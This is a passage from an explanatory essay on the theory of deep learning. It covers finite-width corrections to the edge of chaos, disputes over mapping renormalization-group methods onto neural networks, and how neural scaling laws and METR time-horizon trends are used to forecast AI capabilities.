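These calculations assume infinitely wide layers. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) derives the correction for finite width. In a finite network, each layer multiplies the squared difference by a random factor with mean χ. Suppose this factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so χ = 1. The squared difference averaged over many networks stays constant, but a typical network gets about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Its squared difference therefore shrinks slowly with depth, and preventing this requires χ slightly above 1.

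For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, this moves the edge to a larger weight variance, by about 8/N. The shift is small, but its effect compounds with depth. On the uncorrected edge, the logarithm of the squared gradient falls by an average of 1.68/N per layer. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is therefore e^(−1.68 × 96/64) = 0.08 of its value at the output. On the corrected edge, it is 0.83 of that value. Earlier calculations found no shift because they averaged over many networks, and a few networks with unusually large factors dominate that average.

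The correction made less difference to training results. In Caesar's tests on MNIST, with 96 layers of width 64, networks on the corrected edge reached 90.3 ± 0.6 per cent accuracy, against 89.3 ± 1.0 on the old edge. Networks using a standard initialization rule reached 71.3 per cent. Most of the improvement over the standard rule came from choosing a good position along the edge and scaling the first layer properly.

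The edge is a line, and some points on it are better than others. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained 100-layer networks at many points along it. At the usual learning rates, accuracy on MNIST held steady up to a weight variance of about 2.5 and then dropped. Beyond that point, most neurons saturate, with outputs near −1 or 1 and almost no gradient. Bukva and colleagues concluded that initializing on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. This requirement applies to very deep networks, since under the 6ξ rule shallow ones can also train well away from the edge.

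Even unsaturated networks on the edge lose information with depth. The formula for ε_ℓ tends to 1/(cℓ) whatever the value of ε₀, so pairs of inputs that began with different degrees of similarity end up about equally similar. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that this information survives to infinite depth only at a single point. For tanh, that point is the end of the line at which the bias variance is zero. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks.

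### Why depth does not give a scaling law

The edge of chaos concerns how signals change with depth in an untrained network, whereas scaling laws concern how the loss of trained networks changes as models and datasets grow. Neither the loss nor the number of training examples appears in χ. On the edge, ε falls as 1/ℓ for any smooth nonlinear function, and no known derivation connects that exponent to the 0.34 or 0.37 in the Chinchilla fits.

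Kaplan and colleagues' shape experiments make a connection even less likely. By the 6ξ rule, a plain 6-layer network needs a correlation length of only one layer, which allows any χ from about 0.37 up to 1. Their 6-layer model did nearly as well as a much deeper one, so its loss can hardly depend on an infinite correlation length.

Transformers also differ from plain networks because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization, which resets the size of the signals. Both help signals and gradients pass through deep networks without precise tuning of the weights. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed, as a "somewhat bold hypothesis", that the same critical point controls a broad class of architectures. That remains possible, but Caesar notes that skip connections change the equations and that training moves the weights away from their initial values.

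### Layers as renormalization steps

Successive layers of a trained network often turn fine detail into broader features, much as RG averages out detail step by step. Mehta and Schwab tried to make this analogy exact by comparing a method from physics with an early type of neural network.

The method is the variational RG that Leo Kadanoff and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Let the spins v of a lattice have a probability proportional to e^(−H(v)). Kadanoff's method adds a smaller set of coarse spins h and couples them to the original ones through an adjustable function T(v, h). Summing over the original spins leaves a description of the coarse ones:

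e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

One then adjusts T so that both descriptions have nearly the same free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations. The step is exact if T meets the trace condition:

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

The neural network is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, with connections only between the two groups. It assigns each joint configuration a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), and training adjusts E until the visible units follow the distribution of the data. The hidden units can then serve as data for another machine stacked on top.

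Mehta and Schwab linked the two by setting

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

Substituting this into Kadanoff's sum cancels H and leaves Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)). Up to a constant, this is the machine's distribution over its hidden units, so the coarse spins and the hidden units follow the same distribution. The trace condition becomes Σ_h e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(−H(v)), which holds when the machine reproduces the data perfectly.

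They illustrated the mapping on Ising models. For the one-dimensional chain, they built a network by hand whose layers remove every second spin. For the two-dimensional lattice, they trained a stack of machines with 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on configurations just above the critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's original picture of renormalization. A penalty on the weights forced each unit to use few connections but did not favour neighbouring spins over distant ones, so the network learned the compact blocks from the data.

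### What the mapping proves

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) objected that the renormalization group (RG) has little to do with unsupervised learning, the modelling of data without labels. Under their definition, a renormalization step must keep the system's form and change only its parameters, so that the step can be repeated. They also gave a counterexample in which the hidden variables preserve the free energy but the model gets the distribution of the visible variables wrong.

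Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, replied that preserving the free energy, a single number, is never enough. Their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. They acknowledged that a misprint in their first paper had made the two conditions look equivalent. They did not respond to the wider claims about RG and neural networks.

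The reply answers the counterexample, but the trace condition is too weak to identify renormalization. Suppose we set each hidden spin by tossing a coin, ignoring the visible spins. With M hidden spins, e^T is 2^(−M) for each of the 2^M possible outcomes, so the sum is 1 and the condition holds. Yet the hidden spins carry no information about the lattice, including its large-scale features. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, also constructed examples that satisfy the 2014 equations without performing an RG flow. They concluded that the argument shows only that some aspects of this kind of learning are consistent with RG.

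The mapping also lacks the parts of RG that explain power laws. It has no rescaling step, and the hidden units need not interact in the same way as the visible ones, so there is no fixed set of couplings to follow from layer to layer and no flow towards a fixed point. The chain example does flow to J = 0, but only because Mehta and Schwab built the known solution into the network. The mapping also does not predict how loss scales, because it does not relate how closely a machine matches its data to the machine's size or the number of training examples. Mehta and Schwab left open how much of the theory of fixed points and universality would carry over.

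### Tests on magnets

In later experiments, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng compared the patterns generated by trained machines with those produced by RG. The patterns agreed at the largest scales but differed at smaller ones.

A trained machine can also generate a sequence of configurations by repeatedly passing one from the visible units to the hidden units and back. *Short sighted deep learning* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues, 2020) reports that in earlier work on the ordinary Ising model, such sequences ended at the critical point. RG instead leads away from the critical point, since even the slightest deviation from the critical temperature grows with each step.

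They then repeated the tests on a lattice where distant spins also interact, with a strength that falls as the cube of the distance. This time the sequences did not even reach the right exponents for the critical point. A stack of machines appeared to move towards low temperatures, while RG moved towards high ones. De Mello Koch and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from experiments on a single system.

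In *Towards quantifying information flows*, Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) looked for a common pattern in how relative entropy, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, changes in Ising models and neural networks. It rose steadily and then levelled off, both as they removed spins from the Ising models and as signals passed through a random network. The curves didn't appear to depend on the phase of the two-dimensional lattice or the network, so relative entropy can't show that a network is critical or that it has the same fixed point as a magnet.

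### Renormalizing a learning curve

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) comes much closer to RG as physicists use it. The paper applies RG to the learning curve itself and includes both the rescaling and the flow.

They start with data whose modes have strengths λ_k = k^(−1−a), and with a network so wide that its outputs form a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The network then learns each mode independently. From D examples, it captures on average this fraction of mode k:

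λ_k/(λ_k + κ/D)

where κ is the strength of the regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely. With a = 1 and D/κ = 10,000, the network learns 99 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1 per cent of mode 1,000. The boundary between learned and unlearned modes lies at

k* = (D/κ)^(1/(1+a))

An RG step averages over the weakest modes, which cannot be learned from the available data. It then renumbers the remaining modes so that their indices span the original range, and rescales the outputs to match. The procedure stops at k*, when no unlearnable modes are left. If the squared size of mode k in the target function falls as k^(−1−b), the error from unlearned modes falls with dataset size D as D^(−b/(1+a)). Summing the error over those modes directly gives the same exponent, so RG is not needed for this result.

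The RG procedure becomes useful when the modes interact, as they do in networks of finite width. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent this interaction by a weak extra term proportional to the square of the total squared error. Each RG step strengthens the interaction relative to the rest. But more data moves k* further down the list, so the procedure stops sooner and the interaction grows less. As data increase, weakly nonlinear networks therefore behave more and more like the Gaussian process, and networks with different interactions approach the same learning curve.

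Corrections to the leading power law can fade slowly. In the main numerical example from Peraza Coppola and colleagues, where a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the largest part of the loss comes from random variation in the network's outputs and falls as D^(−0.17). The slowest-shrinking correction falls as D^(−0.33), so halving its size relative to the largest part takes 64 times as much data. They accept that such corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

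The interaction also differs from the usual RG case because it has a scaling interval instead of a single scaling dimension. In most physical systems, shortening the list of modes by a factor s multiplies an interaction by s^γ, where γ is its scaling dimension. Here the interaction pairs each mode with itself, and the modes are discrete, so renumbering widens the gaps between them. Contributions from the average error vary smoothly from mode to mode and grow as s^γ. Contributions from the random fluctuations of individual modes lack one factor of s and grow only as s^(γ−1). The scaling interval therefore runs from γ − 1 to γ. In the simplest case, b = 1 + a, γ is 2(1 + a), so the whole interval is positive and every contribution grows.

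The equations depend explicitly on how many modes have already been removed, so they have no equivalent of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which physicists use to explain the exponents of three-dimensional magnets. The exponents of the learning curve come instead from a and b, which the theory assumes. The theory can explain why different networks might share a scaling law on the same data, but not why the data have a power-law spectrum. Data with different a and b would still give different exponents, unlike in Liu and Gore's proposal.

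In another simulation, the team cut the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 and used the RG equations to choose a new regularization and interaction strength. The new system's average error then matched the original's in each mode they shared. The errors matched only with strong regularization, where the theory predicts the same error on training and test data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues have yet to extend the method to wider networks or compare its exponents with those of real networks.

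## What can scale invariance tell us about future capabilities?

Developers can extrapolate a loss curve without knowing why it follows a power law. As long as the law holds, its exponent is the same at every model size, so they can measure it on small models and apply it to large ones. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

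We can't infer from scale invariance where it stops holding. Rough measurements at short distances aren't enough to determine the correlation length of a nearly critical magnet, and a scaling law could similarly break down at a model size nobody has tried yet.

### The breakdown predicted in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues calculated a point beyond which their own scaling trends could not all hold. Their fits implied that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, while the number of training tokens D grew only as C^0.26. Substituting that growth in data into their data law, L ∝ D^(−0.095), gives a loss L that falls as about C^(−0.025). Under their compute law, the loss falls twice as fast, as C^(−0.050). The two curves must eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than is possible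 under the data law.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute (8.6 × 10^23 operations), 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. The caveat was sensible, since the paper's rounded constants put the crossing at about 10^5 petaflop/s-days. The paper also conjectures that the crossing might be where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the text's entropy.

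Chinchilla came close to this point in 2022. Training it took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations and 1.4 trillion tokens, but it had only 70 billion parameters, a fourteenth of the predicted size. The advice to put most of the compute into model size turned out to be wrong, and the loss did not stop falling. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each roughly as C^0.5. Under the 2020 data law, the loss would then fall as C^(−0.0475), almost parallel to the compute law, which moves the crossing far beyond any feasible training run. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 44 times the compute at the predicted crossing.

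The conjecture about entropy is harder to judge. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69, close to the conjectured 1.7, but the 2024 refit raised that estimate to 1.82. The conjecture was also based on different text and a different vocabulary from Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, so the losses per token are not directly comparable.

### How small errors grow

A small error in the estimated exponent leads to a large error in the predicted compute. If the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times.

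| Source of the exponent | Compute exponent a | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Compute to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Chinchilla constants | 0.154 | 91 times | 3.3 million times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 2024 refit | 0.178 | 49 times | 410,000 times |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of less than two for a halving, but by a factor of eight for a tenfold cut.

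Leaving out the loss floor causes larger errors and can more than halve a fitted exponent. With the 2022 formula and unlimited data, a log-log line through the total losses at 10^9 and 10^10 parameters has a slope of 0.043, about an eighth of the true exponent. Extending the line to 10^11 parameters gives a loss of 1.68, which is below the floor of 1.69, whereas the formula gives 1.76. A forecaster who omits the floor therefore expects the total loss to fall too far and underestimates how quickly the reducible part shrinks.

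Even the way parameters are counted affects the fitted exponents. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables, which make up most of a very small model but little of a large one. In a set of models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), excluding these tables reduces the smallest from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million, but the largest only from 902 million to 826 million. The largest model is therefore 174 times the size of the smallest by one count and about 2,500 times by the other, so the fitted exponents differ. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the main discrepancy between the 2020 and 2022 laws by switching between the two counts.

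### From loss to ability

People mostly care about the loss because they want to know what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues were cautious from the start about inferring capabilities from the loss. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth overall trend doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

Smooth improvement can look sudden when a task has all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p^10, which is 0.1 per cent at p = 0.5, 3 per cent at 0.7, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. On a chart, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although p rose steadily.

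Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explained many reported jumps. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps turned into gradual curves. Partial credit is useful because it reveals progress before the all-or-nothing score starts to move. The threshold is still real for the user, though, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later studies that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

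Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow the loss predictably. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39 per cent) closely fit a formula in which the score is a linear function of the exponentiated loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

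Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On one set of commonsense questions, scores went up and down in one group's experiments and scaled cleanly in another's. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Some of the irregularity is probably an artefact of small experiments, since one task with no apparent trend showed one when the models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

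The link between loss and ability is strongest when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes, architectures or tokenizers differ. But developers change their data between generations of models, so they have to measure the link again each time.

### A toy forecast for long tasks

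On long tasks, errors accumulate. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps. An agent has the same small chance h of a fatal error at every step, so it completes a task of T steps with probability (1 − h)^T, or about e^(−hT). The task length at which it succeeds half the time is

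T₅₀ ≈ 0.69/h

When h is 1 per cent, T₅₀ is 69 steps, and halving h doubles T₅₀. Ord found that this curve fitted early data on agents fairly well, although human success rates on the same tasks fell more slowly as the tasks got longer.

Combining Ord's model with a scaling law gives an illustrative forecast. Suppose h is proportional to the reducible loss, and this loss falls as C^(−1/6). T₅₀ then grows as C^(1/6), so doubling the length of task an agent can complete takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute.

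METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to T₅₀. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. In the toy model, training compute would have to grow about a million-fold a year to match that rate.

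Actual growth is much slower than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity now grow about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Even at fivefold growth a year, a 64-fold increase takes 2.6 years. If compute grew at that fivefold rate, METR's horizon would be rising roughly as C^1.4 rather than C^0.17.

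The assumption about h is one likely source of error. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which don't affect whether a task succeeds, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can still succeed after making many of them. Training compute is also only one of several inputs. Better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, spend extra compute at run time, which C does not include.

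Reinforcement learning may matter most here because it directly rewards a model for completing tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to it, since a computer can check the answers in both fields. Progress is weaker where answers are hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

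AI may also be speeding up AI research itself. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it has sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about two. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the speed-up as evidence against the view that a compute shortage already prevents extra research labour from helping, but thinks such a bottleneck could still appear later.

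### Trends in time have a characteristic scale

METR's time-horizon trend is exponential in calendar time, so it is not scale-invariant. Doubling the elapsed time from 3.6 to 7.2 months doubles the horizon, while doubling it from 36 to 72 months multiplies the horizon by 1,024. The doubling time of 3.6 months is a characteristic scale, like ℓ in e^(−x/ℓ).

A power law could still produce such a trend. If the time horizon were a power of compute and compute grew exponentially, the horizon would grow exponentially too. But its doubling time would then depend on how fast companies bought chips, which no scaling law determines, so the case for extending METR's trend has to rest on evidence about the trend itself.

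*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps on METR's logarithmic axis may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so difficulty is not scale-invariant in task length.

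Forecasts based on the older trend have been too low. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had guessed 24 hours in January, but by March thought this was much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By November, METR's figure for public models had risen to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, quite close to the January guess.

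The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scale invariance doesn't apply to the index because its zero is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every score would change the ratios between scores but nothing else.

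The index's trend has also bent at least once. Extended to November 2026, the slower line gives about 146, while the faster line, which Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the faster line. Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point, and although a second bend is possible, one score at the edge of the expected range can't establish it.

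### The dispute over extrapolation

Jared Kaplan, the physicist who led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, expects scaling to continue. At a Y Combinator event in June 2025, he said it would take a lot to convince him that the scaling laws had stopped working. In his experience, when scaling seemed to have broken, the cause was usually a mistake in the training. His expectation is a reasonable starting assumption for the loss, given how far the trend has already extended, but it is weaker support for a forecast of abilities, which depend on much more than the loss.

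Ord interprets the same laws as evidence of poor returns. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he pointed out that with the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. That figure applies to the total loss, which has a floor and may be impossible to halve. For the reducible loss, the factor is between 49 and 91. Ord's economic point still holds, because two halvings at 64 times each take 4,096 times the compute. Money, chips and electricity are limited, even if the relation between loss and compute has no characteristic scale.

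In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as run-time reasoning does for the same gain. If a gain took 100 times more compute through run-time reasoning, it would take about 10,000 times more through reinforcement learning.

Others doubt that benchmark trends describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because these horizons are derived from another index, the discrepancy counts against the extrapolation more than against METR's own measurements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2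 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Benchmark scores can follow a steady trend while models fall far short at real work, and that gap could close quickly or slowly without changing the trend.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), offered a formula for curves whose slope changes. With a single break, it is

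y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ well below the size d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f controls how gradual the change is. The break at d is a characteristic scale, and if it is sharp, there is almost no sign of it at smaller sizes. With f = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.3, the part of y above its floor is within 0.003 per cent of the unbroken power law at half of d. Random variation between training runs would hide a deviation that small, so a developer whose largest model was half of d would see a straight line and could not tell that it was about to bend.
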